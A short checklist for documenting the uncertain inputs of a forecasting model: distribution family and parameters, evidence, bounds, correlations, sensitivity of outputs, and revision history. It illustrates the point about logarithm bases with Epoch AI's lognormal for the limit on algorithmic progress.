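- **Distribution.** The family, its parameters and the scale. Epoch AI gives the limit on algorithmic progress as a lognormal with parameters 1.65 and 0.656. It explains that these describe the underlying normal distribution, so the median is e^1.65, or about 5 OOM. A reader who assumed base-10 logarithms would get 45 OOM.
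- **Evidence.** The data or the people behind the numbers, with the date. If an expert gave percentiles, the documentation should show them beside the fitted ones.
- **Bounds.** Whether each bound is a real limit or a percentile, how the model treats draws beyond it, and how much probability the cut removed. Any probability of "never" belongs here too.
- **Dependence.** Which inputs it's correlated with, and whether the model draws it once per run or repeatedly.
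- **Influence.** How the main outputs change when the modeler refits the input with other families and when its median moves by a plausible amount. Early and late probabilities need their own figures, because the median can hide both.
- **Revisions.** What changed, when and why, together with the version of the code that produced the published results.
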